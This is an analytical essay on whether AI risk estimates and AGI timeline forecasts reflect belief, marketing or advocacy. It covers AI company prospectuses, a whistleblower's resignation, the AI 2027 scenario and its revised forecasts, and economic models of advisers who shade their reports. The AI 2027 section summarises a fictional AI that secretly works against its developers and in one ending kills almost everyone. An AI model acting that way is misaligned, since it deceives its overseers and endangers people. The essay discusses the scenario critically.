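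There is better evidence that fear of AI hurts AI companies. Gizmodo, citing a CNBC report, wrote that Anthropic's prospectus (the document that describes a company to potential investors) would list public hostility to AI as a key risk. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that investors in June also had to consider that the government could shut the company down. According to 锦缎, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't list its shares in 2026 because the timing was wrong amid the controversy over AI safety. This suggests he didn't think fear would help him sell them, though the listing had reportedly been slipping toward 2027 already.

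Safety helps sell Anthropic's products. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to the company's brand, but advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow product releases. A customer might well pay more for AI from the company that takes the dangers most seriously, so the best advertisement for Anthropic would say that AI is extremely dangerous and that Anthropic knows how to make it safe.

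Hubinger said the first part and contradicted the second. A marketing department would probably not want investors to read that the company had no plan for its central problem. The State of AI argued that if the company played down the risk in its prospectus, Hubinger, its own head of alignment science, would be on record contradicting the filing. If it didn't, it would have to tell investors about the possible end of humanity, which Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called "a doozy of a risk factor".

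Fear marketing is therefore a poor explanation of Hubinger's post. It is more plausible as a partial explanation of Amodei's essay, because Amodei is the chief executive and his essay presented the danger alongside a plan his company could carry out.

### What Coxon gave up

People usually find a statement against interest, one that goes against what the speaker wants or would profit from, more credible. Coxon seemed to offer a clear example. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

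This is strong evidence that he wasn't trying to profit from a higher share price, because he could have waited two months, collected the shares and then posted the same warning. But he lost the shares by resigning, and would have lost just as much if he had left without a word. The loss therefore shows how badly he wanted to leave, and only indirectly that he believed what he wrote.

He also still owned shares in OpenAI, though how many isn't public. A skeptic who already believes that warnings like his make AI companies look powerful and more valuable can count the shares as a motive. Someone who believes such warnings lower the companies' value will count them as a sign of honesty, because he was then speaking fully against his financial interest.

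Coxon could still gain something other than money from resigning. The resignation made him famous, and fame could bring him influence or a career in advocacy. He had said he was leaving the AI industry, but he could still pursue either. Giving up the shares makes him look more like one of Andreessen's sincere "Baptists" than a self-interested "bootlegger", though he could be sincere and still be wrong.

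Hubinger gave up nothing and still worked for Anthropic, so he looked less credible than Coxon to anyone who judged them by what they had to gain. But he took a different risk by publicly saying something about his employer that its lawyers and sales staff probably didn't want said. Coxon could criticize the company without having to answer to a manager there.

### A sincere estimate that suits the company

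Coxon wrote that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press and express their fear privately. If insiders were exaggerating to promote their companies, they should sound more worried in public than in private. Coxon's account and Marks's remark about senior employees both come from people who were themselves worried, so neither is independent evidence. Still, they agree with what Albergotti and Karpf concluded from outside, and neither Albergotti nor Karpf has much sympathy for Anthropic's business strategy.

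A sincere belief can still spread because it is useful. Imagine 100 people who want to start AI companies, of whom 20 believe AI could transform or destroy the world and 80 believe it will be an ordinary useful technology. Investors looking for enormous returns fund half of the first group and a twentieth of the second. Ten of the 14 funded companies then have founders who believe in extreme outcomes. None of the founders has lied, but because of how investors chose among them, a belief held by a fifth of the people who wanted to start AI companies is held by most of those who run one.

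Fear can also justify a company's existence. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as thinking that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build superintelligence first, despite the risk. For someone who reasons this way, a higher estimate of the danger is another reason to keep working and raise more money. Insiders therefore have little incentive to find any flaws in the reasoning, and outsiders should examine it more carefully, but they can't infer from that incentive whether 10% is too high.

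### Philip Ball's case

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball thinks technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men who build things the rest of us can't comprehend, and that they now seem to believe it themselves. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be lying either. Because the public has accepted the myth, he says, journalists assume that the people who make AI must know best whether it will kill everyone. Ball notes that when Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only express shock.

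Ball thinks the debate should be about the framing rather than the probabilities. In Ball's view, people who argue over whether the chance of extinction is 5% or 20% have already accepted that AI companies are building something godlike, that technical progress can't be stopped, and that the builders are the right people to ask. Arguing over the number also draws attention away from more ordinary harms and from the option of not building the technology. On this view, a company benefits whether the estimate is high or low, and whether or not the employee who gives it is thinking about the company.

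Ball is right that knowing how to train an AI model doesn't make someone good at predicting the end of the world. The skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, most of them superforecasters, put that risk at about 0.1% by 2100. A news report that quotes only people who build AI leaves out that disagreement. Benthall adds that people who warn of extinction should say exactly what the hazard is, because "AI" is too broad a term to be useful. Hubinger did name one, superintelligence that AI systems help to build, but explaining how that would lead to everyone's death takes far more than a post.

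The weakest part of Ball's case is the claim that the AI industry imposed this story on everyone else. Ball himself mentions that Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of the danger years ago, and neither was selling AI. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Benthall, who is critical of these warnings, says such fears helped motivate many of the founders of AI companies. The companies have certainly made the story more prominent, but many of their founders had these fears before they went into business.

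The origin of a belief does not show that it is false. Ball's argument is a good reason to stop treating an AI researcher's estimate as an expert measurement, but someone who rejects Hubinger's authority still has to decide how likely the danger is. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, which makes it hard to call his estimate marketing for a former employer. Ball could still ask why a Nobel Prize for work on AI should make anyone an authority on human extinction.

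## How forecasts of AI timelines are read as hopes, hype or campaigning

People disagree about whether they want powerful AI to arrive soon, as they did about the elections in Stavrova's experiments, so listeners can easily mistake a forecast of when it will arrive for a statement of when the forecaster wants it to.

An early date also suits people with very different aims. An enthusiast may say "superhuman AI by 2027" out of hope, a founder to persuade investors that the payoff is near, and a campaigner to persuade legislators to act now. All three would exaggerate toward an earlier date, so a listener who hears only the date can't tell their motives apart and may assume the one she already suspected. With an extinction estimate, the enthusiast and the campaigner would exaggerate in opposite directions. Late dates can serve a purpose too, such as persuading a government that it needn't regulate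 yet.

A listener who suspects hype can still test the forecast. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to define that prediction precisely enough to be proven wrong. He thought it about 6% likely to come true. He gave the company some credit for making predictions at all, but wished they were more precise and included interim milestones. A company that only wanted attention would do better to make vague forecasts that nobody could prove wrong.

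### A story with two endings

People have read hope, hype and campaigning into *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has its AI do more and more of its research. During 2027 the AI overtakes humans at every task, and researchers find signs that it is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo about this, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to slow down.

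In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues development, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and humans stay in control, though very few people may end up holding power.

Charts and dated predictions accompany the story, and five research supplements cover computing power, timelines, the speed of progress once AI automates research, the goals AI might have, and security. The story also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the text to make it engaging. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

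AI 2027 says in its introduction that its scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". A footnote adds that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation, hoping to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. Its authors write that they "emphatically are not doing this" and hope the events they describe won't happen.

### Forecast or recommendation

Soon after the release, Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, complained in a post that the authors had buried this hope in a footnote. She also asked why they hadn't shown readers where people could step in, if they "*actually*" wanted to avoid this future. Jessica quotes the post in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast conversation with Huang. The footnote complaint is only partly fair, because the introduction said the scenario wasn't a recommendation, and Huang herself noticed a similar reminder at the end.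 Her question is harder to answer, because the story's outcome depends on whether a ten-person committee votes six to four one way or the other.

Kokotajlo replied to Huang that policy recommendations would come later, and would make more sense once people understood where things were heading by default. She wondered why the team hadn't waited and published the forecast and recommendations together. The AI Futures Project's recommendations, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out more than a year later.

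Other critics argued that the scenario works as advocacy whatever its authors intended. Readers reach a fork where a green button leads to survival and a red one to extinction, so slowing down and bringing in outside oversight looks like the right answer. The story is also detailed enough for a White House official to imagine taking those steps. One person who made this argument meant it as praise, and wished more AI safety researchers would put a compelling story first and their evidence on a second page.

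The AI 2027 team gives a different account of the scenario's two endings. They say they finished the race ending first, because it seemed the most plausible, and then wrote a more hopeful one that starts from the same point. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says they included the second ending partly to work out what success would require, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. They tried to write a good ending in which people had plenty of time to make AI safe, but couldn't make the politics realistic.

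This account answers the charge that the authors started from a policy and wrote a story to sell it, but not the argument about the story's effect, which doesn't depend on how they chose the endings. They also concede part of the point. In a box headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", they reject many of the choices made in both endings but say they think choosing to slow down is better than choosing to race.

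Readers disagree about what the scenario advocates, if it advocates anything. The columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance, who had read it, whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. One critic concluded that the authors had failed, because the scenario's arms race with China had overshadowed its warning about safety. Another reader was encouraged that a vice president would consider a pause at all, given Washington's long focus on beating China. Even if the scenario was meant to argue for a slowdown, a powerful reader could also take it as a reason to race.

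### Whether the scenario suits OpenAI

A harsher charge is that the scenario's assumptions suit OpenAI's fundraising. In the story, AI soon speeds up its own development, and the company with the most computing power pulls ahead. In the slowdown ending, the government shuts down the AI projects of OpenBrain's main American competitors and sells OpenBrain most of their computing power. Many readers took OpenBrain, the leading American company, to be OpenAI, and an investor who believed the scenario would have an excellent reason to back it. The charge could be true even if the writers were honest, because people who have spent years around a persuasive pitch may stop noticing its assumptions.

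Defenders of the forecast point out that Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns. The authors also thought the race ending was the more likely one, and few founders would tell investors that their product will probably kill them. The critic answered that leaving a company shows one serious disagreement with it, not that the person has dropped its other beliefs. That is true, but the reply changes the accusation from one about motives to one about mistaken beliefs, which anyone can check without knowing where they came from.

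A different company, Anthropic, is a better place to start looking for a financial motive. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch announcement on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, lists Jonas Vollmer as a team member and mentions that Vollmer's investment firm bought into Anthropic early. Alexander offers this openly, as an example of successful forecasting.

Some critics ignored motives and examined the mathematics. One of the supplements predicts how long a task AI will be able to complete, measured by the time the task takes a person. In one of its two main versions, AI starts with tasks of 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double that length, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *all* future doublings is then

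4.5 + (4.5 × 0.9) + (4.5 × 0.9²) + ... = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

In the model, AI takes less than four years to reach tasks of infinite length, and it would take the same time if it had started with tasks lasting a nanosecond. A defender can reply that the curve only has to be roughly right until AI automates coding. But a model whose starting point can matter so little deserves suspicion, whether its makers wanted AI soon, feared it or had no feelings about it.

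A critic known as titotal described this problem at length. In the AXRP interview, Lifland says titotal made some good points, which led the team to adjust the model, but was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. The team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and maintained that superhuman AI coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

### The year in the title

The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the single year in which they thought powerful AI was most likely to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were later. Many readers mistook 2027 for the year by which the authors thought it would probably arrive.

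An invented forecast shows how the two can differ.

| When AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 22% | 32% |
| 2028 | 18% | 50% |
| 2029 | 12% | 62% |
| Later or never | 38% | 100% |

A forecaster whose most likely year for AGI is 2027, and whose median is the end of 2028, could truthfully call a story "AI 2027" while thinking there is about a two-in-three chance that AGI will take longer.

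*Thoughts on AI 2027*, one researcher's response published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, explains why the median tends to be later than the scenario. The scenario follows the most plausible next step at each stage, so it includes no war over Taiwan and no sudden tariff on computer chips. At least one such shock is likely, even though each is unlikely on its own, and shocks can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. The researcher predicted that people would look back on the scenario and call it too fast, and wished it had included a more visible warning about this.

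AI 2027 takes its title from Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI when the team started writing in early 2024. By February 2025 his median had moved to 2028. The team considered moving the whole story back a year but decided that this would take a lot of time without changing its implications. Alexander subtitled the launch announcement on Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and admitted that the team had kept 2027 partly "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested thinking of the story as faster than about 80% of the futures the team considered possible.

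The title is poor evidence of a plan to alarm people, since its year was originally the lead author's honest median forecast. But the team published a title that sounded more urgent than its median forecasts, and put the correction in a footnote and a blog post. Lifland later accepted that the team probably should have made its uncertainty about timelines clearer in the first release, or taken the time to move the story to a later year. He also told AXRP that the title had led people to focus on the date more than the team expected, and that some were annoyed to learn it wasn't the median.

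In November 2025 the authors added a note to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. One critic thought more disclaimers wouldn't help, because the charts, footnotes and decimal points would still make the forecasts look precise. Lifland agreed that the forecasts relied heavily on guesswork, but he worried that a stronger warning would lead some readers to dismiss work he considered among the best available.

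### Later dates, then earlier ones

In the nine months after *AI 2027* was published, its authors' forecasts moved later. The AI Futures Project lists their median forecasts for AGI in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
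| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

One reason was the AI Futures Project's new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

The press treated the change as a retreat. The *Guardian*'s story, which the Irish Examiner ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer". Both labels present a forecast of when AI will reach certain abilities as a forecast of when people will die, and "Doomsayer" describes the forecaster more than his claim.

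According to the AI Futures Project, several articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027, or compared their old mode with their new medians. Some also attributed to Kokotajlo the later dates that the project's website displayed by default, which were based on Lifland's assumptions. Comparing a mode with a median exaggerates the change. If a bare year means the middle of that year, as in the project's graph, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years, but the gap between the old mode of 2027 and his new median of December 2030 is about three and a half. The authors conceded that it was easy to compare the wrong figures because they hadn't displayed their old medians prominently.

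In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace on the measures they could quantify, though most of the other predictions were on schedule. By July they put the figure at about 75%. These estimates were more useful than the response Jessica had expected, which was to explain away failed predictions by saying that the general trend still held.

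The forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported dates that were slightly earlier still.

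The sharp change came on November 10, with the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected AI soonest, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Their main evidence was an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI Researcher Changes His Story") describes how METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speedup. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the 1.7-fold acceleration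 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4%. They calculated that it put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario that the press had declared too fast in January.

The Chinese article presents the new forecast as a sign that even the boldest forecasters can underestimate AI. It also tells readers that the 80% is a guess and that METR removed some supporting evidence from the public version of its report. It quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the new forecast filled him with fear, sadness and anger. His reaction is evidence against reading his early date as enthusiasm, but not against reading it as campaigning, because a frightened person has good reason to campaign. Lifland and colleagues campaigned in the same post, calling it "incredibly urgent"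 to pause AI development or slow it substantially. In 2025 they had left their recommendations for a later document, but this time readers saw the forecast and the plea together.

A forecaster's full record of revisions is better evidence of motive than any single forecast. Suppose a listener thinks a group of forecasters is equally likely to be honest or to be campaigning by choosing dates for effect. She expects 50% of an honest group's revisions to move the date later, but only 20% of a campaigning group's, with the rest moving it earlier. If the group moves its date later, her estimate that it is campaigning should fall from 50% to 29%. If it then moves the date earlier, her estimate should rise only to 39%. These rates are invented, and a clever campaigner might publish a later date to look honest. Still, a listener who remembers only the move to an earlier date will be too suspicious.

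### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. A forecast of superhuman AI in 2027 could be self-fulfilling if it leads companies and governments to hurry to build it first, or self-defeating if it leads them to take precautions that delay it. Some experts keep their timelines private to avoid encouraging a rush to build it.

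In their conversation, Huang gives venture capital as an example of the first effect. Investors fund a technology because of the hype, and the money then helps it win the market. Jessica compares AI forecasts to the early Cold War, when each side interpreted the other's moves as preparation for escalation and responded in ways that caused more escalation. She contrasts AI forecasts with predictions about who would become the next pope, which had no influence on the result.

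Kokotajlo told Huang that the team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. She thought he was probably underrating the team's influence. The size of the audience supports her view, since Lifland put the response to the scenario at around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. But neither the number of readers nor Vance's answer shows that the scenario sped up or slowed down any company.

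When people respond to a forecast, even an honest forecaster may struggle to find the right number. Suppose she thinks superhuman AI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if governments do nothing, and a 10% chance if they step in. Suppose also that governments take her so seriously that the chance they step in equals the probability she publishes.

- If she publishes 60%, the real chance becomes (0.4 × 60%) + (0.6 × 10%) = 30%, so her forecast is twice as high as it should be.
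- If she publishes 40%, the real chance becomes (0.6 × 60%) + (0.4 × 10%) = 40%, and her forecast is right.

No government responds to forecasts this reliably, but the example shows that publishing the best forecast can make it wrong. The forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing "60% if governments do nothing", which stays correct whatever they do. The AI Futures Project's condition that nobody deliberately slows down has the same effect.

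If a predicted year passes without superhuman AI, that alone doesn't show that the forecast was bad. An event given a 32% chance should fail to happen about two times in three, and a warning that people heeded may have prevented the event it described. That second explanation needs evidence, because anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning worked. A heeded warning wouldn't explain the slow progress of 2025. The forecasters attributed their later dates to having expected too much from AI's help with research, and didn't credit anyone's precautions.

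The November forecast will be easier to judge. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and the leading companies have kept going at full speed, the forecast will have failed, though "likely" leaves some room for bad luck. If the companies have paused, the forecast's condition won't have been met. A delay of a few months at one or two companies would be harder to judge, because the forecasters and their critics could argue over whether the slowdown was "substantial".

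## How the fear of seeming biased changes an honest forecaster's report

An AI researcher who expects listeners to take her for an advocate may change what she tells them, even if she doesn't want to mislead anyone. Economists have mathematically modeled advisers in this position, but their examples come from politics, finance and hiring, so applying the models to AI needs justification.

### An honest adviser under suspicion

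Morris (2001) starts *Political Correctness* with a social scientist who advises a policymaker on affirmative action. She isn't racist, but she has concluded that the policy is a poor way to fight racism. If she says so, the policymaker will think she is more likely to be racist and give less weight to her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is a mistake.

Morris turns this story into a game, which works the same way with AI risk in place of affirmative action:

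1. The risk is either high or low, and both are equally likely.
2. An adviser sees evidence that points to "high" or "low". It is right more often than not, but not always.
3. She tells a listener "high" or "low". Saying either costs her nothing, and he can't check her evidence.
4. The listener chooses how many precautions to take. The likelier he thinks it is that the risk is high, the more he takes.
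5. The truth comes out, and he revises his opinion of the adviser.
6. The same adviser advises him on a new question.

The listener doesn't know whether his adviser is honest or biased. An honest adviser shares his goal of matching precautions to the risk, while a biased adviser wants as many precautions as possible whatever the risk. Morris notes that the same mathematics applies to an adviser who sincerely wants the right precautions but was certain the risk was high before she saw any evidence. A listener can therefore suspect bias without thinking the adviser is lying.

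The honest adviser in this game cares about her reputation only because the listener will give her later advice less weight if he thinks she is biased.

### Being right and still losing trust

Suppose the evidence is right 80% of the time. Of 1,000 speakers, 300 are advocates who always say "high", and 700 honestly report what their evidence suggests. Half of the honest speakers have evidence of high risk, so 350 of them also say "high", which brings the total to 650.

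The risk is high in 280 of the 350 cases where an honest speaker says "high", but in only 150 of the 300 where an advocate does. A listener who hears "high" should therefore put the chance of high risk at 430 out of 650, or 66%. If he knew the speaker was honest, he would put it at 80%. Only honest speakers say "low", so hearing it lowers his estimate to 20%.

In Morris's notation, λ is the share of honest advisers and γ is how often the evidence is right. If honest advisers report truthfully and biased ones always say "high", the listener's belief in high risk after hearing "high" is

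(1 − λ + λγ) ÷ (2 − λ) = (0.3 + 0.56) ÷ 1.3 = 66%

A speaker who says "high" also looks more like an advocate. The chance that she is one rises from 30% to 46% (300 out of 650), while a speaker who says "low" can't be one.

An honest forecaster who says "high" doesn't win back all the trust she lost, even if she turns out to be right. When the risk proves high, 280 of the 430 people who said "high" are honest. That is 65%, less than the 70% the listener started with. All the advocates said "high" too, so being right doesn't set her apart from them. Someone who wrongly said "low" keeps the listener's full trust, because no advocate would have said it. Morris proves that whenever the messages carry any information, saying "high" reduces the listener's trust in the adviser, whether or not it is true.

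The lost trust weakens her advice on the next question, as the same formula shows.

| What she said | What the risk turned out to be | Chance that she is honest | Listener's belief in high risk if she says "high" next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | High or low | 100% | 80% |
| "High" | High | 65% | 64% |
| "High" | Low | 32% | 56% |

An honest adviser with evidence of high risk therefore has a reason to report that the risk is low. The listener will take too few precautions this time, but he will believe her when she warns him about something else.

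Morris measures the harm of a bad decision by the square of the gap between the precautions taken and the precautions needed. By that measure, the false "low" in this example does far more harm now than the lost trust would do later, so the adviser should tell the truth unless the later decision matters about 22 times as much as the present one. That exception may not be rare, because the later decision can stand for a whole career of advice, and one answer in one interview may matter very little.

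### How shading spreads

Suppose that half of the honest speakers with evidence of high risk say "low" to avoid looking like advocates. This is shading, which means publishing an estimate that differs from one's own because of how people will receive it.

| | Every honest speaker reports truthfully | Half of those with "high" evidence say "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers out of 1,000 who say "high" | 650 | 475 |
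| Listener's belief in high risk after "high" | 66% | 61% |
| Listener's belief in high risk after "low" | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that a speaker who says "high" is an advocate | 46% | 63% |

Both messages now carry less information. "Low" loses the most, because a third of the people who say it have evidence for "high". The honest speakers who still say "high" look more suspicious than before, though their behavior hasn't changed.

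Advisers also have more reason to start shading when their colleagues already do. A false "low" does less harm because it reassures listeners less, and an honest "high" loses the adviser more trust. Shading becomes worthwhile when the later decision matters about five times as much as the present one, instead of 22 times. An adviser who thinks it matters ten times as much would tell the truth if her colleagues did, but would shade if half of them were shading.

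If every honest adviser said "low" regardless of her evidence, the listener would learn nothing from either message and would stay at 50%. Morris proves that when future advice matters enough, advisers convey no information in the first round. Honest advisers make their advice uninformative by trying to set themselves apart from biased ones. Biased advisers then gain nothing by saying "high", since nobody would believe them.

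Suspicion also has benefits for the listener. In Morris's game, biased advisers sometimes truthfully say "low" to protect their reputations, and the listener gradually learns whom to trust. Whether he is better off overall depends on the game's parameters, but he gains from tracking reputations as long as honest advisers keep telling the truth.

### Why moderates go quiet

Morris built on an informal argument that the economist Loury made in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*. Loury imagines a community that shuns people who offend its values. The members most loyal to those values usually also care most about staying in the community, so they avoid remarks that might sound disloyal. That leaves the remarks to people who care less about belonging, so such a remark becomes real evidence of disloyalty.

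Loury's example is the 1980s campaign to make American universities sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Some university presidents hated apartheid but doubted that selling would help. Loury thinks the presidents most committed to racial equality gave in early, because they had the most to lose from looking indifferent to it. The remaining opponents increasingly were people who cared little about the cause, which made it harder for a committed president to voice doubts. He claims only that universities often decided without a proper debate, not that selling the shares was wrong.

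He compares this with Gresham's law in economics, by which people hoard good coins and spend bad ones until only the bad ones circulate. Moderates similarly keep their opinions to themselves, so public debate can become more polarized than public opinion. Loury's later essay, *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, treats such silence as a coordination failure, in which people would do better if they all changed their behavior, but no one gains by changing alone.

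Silence does less damage than shading in the AI example. If half of the honest speakers with evidence of high risk said nothing instead of saying "low", hearing "low" would still reduce the listener's belief to 20%. But "high" would be just as suspicious as it is with shading, and advocates would make up 36% of the people he heard from instead of 30%.

Different communities hear different AI risk estimates as disloyal. A 10% chance of extinction may unsettle colleagues at a company that sells AI, and a 0.1% chance those at an AI safety organization. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, took the risk seriously but felt uneasy about estimates as high as 80% by 2070, partly because of "community epistemic problems" and a tendency for some arguments to be found and passed on more than others. If Loury's argument applies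 here, the people who most want to belong to the AI safety community are the least likely to publish such doubts, and outsiders would hear them mainly from people who are easy to dismiss as hostile.

Speakers can't escape suspicion just by saying they mean well. Loury gives the example of "Some of my best friends are ..., but", which people once said to show they weren't prejudiced and listeners now take as a sign of prejudice. In the AI example, an advocate could say "I'm not an advocate" as easily as anyone else, so the listener should still put the chance that the speaker is an advocate at 46%. A costly act, such as Jacob Coxon giving up his Anthropic shares, is better evidence than a denial.

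Forecasters can also avoid seeming biased by using vague language, which lets different listeners hear what they want. An AI researcher who talks about "serious risks" may satisfy colleagues who fear extinction without alarming customers who think she means fraud, but neither group learns what she thinks.

### When discounting leads to exaggeration

The fear of being ignored can also push estimates up. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20%, but knows that her listener halves every estimate he hears from people in her field. To make him believe 20%, she has to say 40%. If he catches on and starts dividing by four, she has to say 80%. If he then divides by eight, she would have to say 160%, which is impossible.

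One reader who replied to Sempere's post on the Effective Altruism Forum found the arguments of worried AI experts fairly persuasive but chose to "defer at a discount", and ended up with an estimate near 5%. The reader added that this discounting could encourage experts to give increasingly extreme probabilities, so that the discounted figures would be closer to what the experts believed. Someone else replied that such an incentive could exist but didn't seem to be having an effect. The exchange shows that at least one person discounts experts' AI estimates, but it isn't evidence that experts inflate their estimates in response.

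Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* shows how exaggeration can become normal even when lying hurts the speaker. In his model, speakers almost always claim more than they would if the listener already knew the truth, and some of them make the highest claim possible, which for a probability is 100%. If every AI forecaster doubled her estimate, anyone who believed the chance of catastrophe was 50% or more would have to say 100%, and listeners couldn't tell someone who believed 50% from someone who was nearly certain.

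Below that ceiling, exaggeration does no harm if everyone knows about it, because a listener who knows that all forecasters double their estimates can halve them. But a listener who doesn't know who is exaggerating, and halves every estimate, will turn an honest 20% into 10%. A newcomer who takes an inflated 40% at face value will think the risk is twice as high as the speaker does.

A forecaster's best response to suspicion therefore depends on how listeners discount her estimates. If they shrink every estimate by the same fraction, she can compensate by giving a higher one. If high estimates make them suspicious, as in Morris's game, raising hers makes them more suspicious. Real listeners probably react in both ways to some degree.

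How much time a forecaster thinks she has left also matters. Advisers in Morris's final round have no future influence to protect, so the honest ones tell the truth. Someone who expects superhuman AI next year may feel that she is already in the final round. On this reasoning, people with the shortest timelines have the least reason to play down the danger, and they may be the most tempted to exaggerate it if they think listeners automatically discount what they say.

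### Forecasters who want to look well informed

Forecasters may change their estimates even when nobody suspects them of wanting a policy. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, study forecasters who don't care what people do with their forecasts but want a reputation for having good information. An honest forecast in their model is a weighted average:

honest forecast = (τs + νμ) ÷ (τ + ν)

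Here μ is the consensus that everybody knows, s is what the forecaster's own evidence suggests, and ν and τ measure how precise the consensus and her evidence are.

Suppose the consensus is that AGI will arrive in 2036, and a researcher's own evidence, which is as precise as the consensus, points to 2028. Her honest forecast is the midpoint, 2032. Listeners who trust her and know the consensus can work out that her evidence pointed to 2028. But she expects AGI in 2032, so she also expects her evidence to look four years off once AGI arrives. She would look better informed if listeners thought her evidence had pointed to 2032, and she can make them think so by publishing 2034, the midpoint between 2032 and the consensus.

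Listeners who see through this will stop taking her forecast at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters who want to look skilled then can't convey their exact evidence. In the simplest case, the researcher can credibly tell people only whether her evidence points to a date before or after 2036.

A prize for the most accurate forecast has the opposite effect. If many people compete and the winners share the prize, being right pays more when fewer others are right. Most competitors stay fairly close to the consensus, so the researcher gains by moving away from it. When many competitors all reason this way, she gives her own evidence a weight of 62% instead of 50%.

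| What the researcher wants | The year she publishes |
|---|---|
| To be as accurate as possible | 2032 |
| To look well informed to listeners who take her at face value | 2034 |
| To win a contest for the closest forecast | 2031 |

Economic forecasters seem to behave more like contestants. In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) analyzed published forecasts of US gross national product growth from 1972 to 2004. They estimate that forecasters gave their private information a weight of 27%, about twice the 13% an honest forecaster would have given it. Competition for attention would explain this, but the researchers acknowledge that overconfidence would too. The forecasters may also have started from different assumptions about the economy, which would make them look more eager to stand out than they were.

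If public attention makes forecasts more spread out, anonymous forecasts should be closer together. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts were more spread out in an anonymous survey of professional forecasters. This is weak evidence against the contest explanation, because forecasters often seem to give anonymous surveys the same numbers they have prepared for publication.

AI forecasters have reasons both to stand out and to stay near the consensus. A researcher who was the only one to predict the right year for superhuman AI would become famous, while a young researcher who strayed far from the consensus and was wrong might lose standing. A worried forecaster may publish a milder estimate than she believes, either to stay near the consensus or to avoid being suspected of political motives, and the two can look alike.

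### How well the models fit AI

Morris's game depends on evidence that listeners can't check. If advisers could prove what their evidence was, concern for their reputations would keep them honest. A researcher's judgment about how superintelligence would behave is hard to check, but listeners can examine published arguments and test results, so her reputation matters most to people who hear only her estimate.

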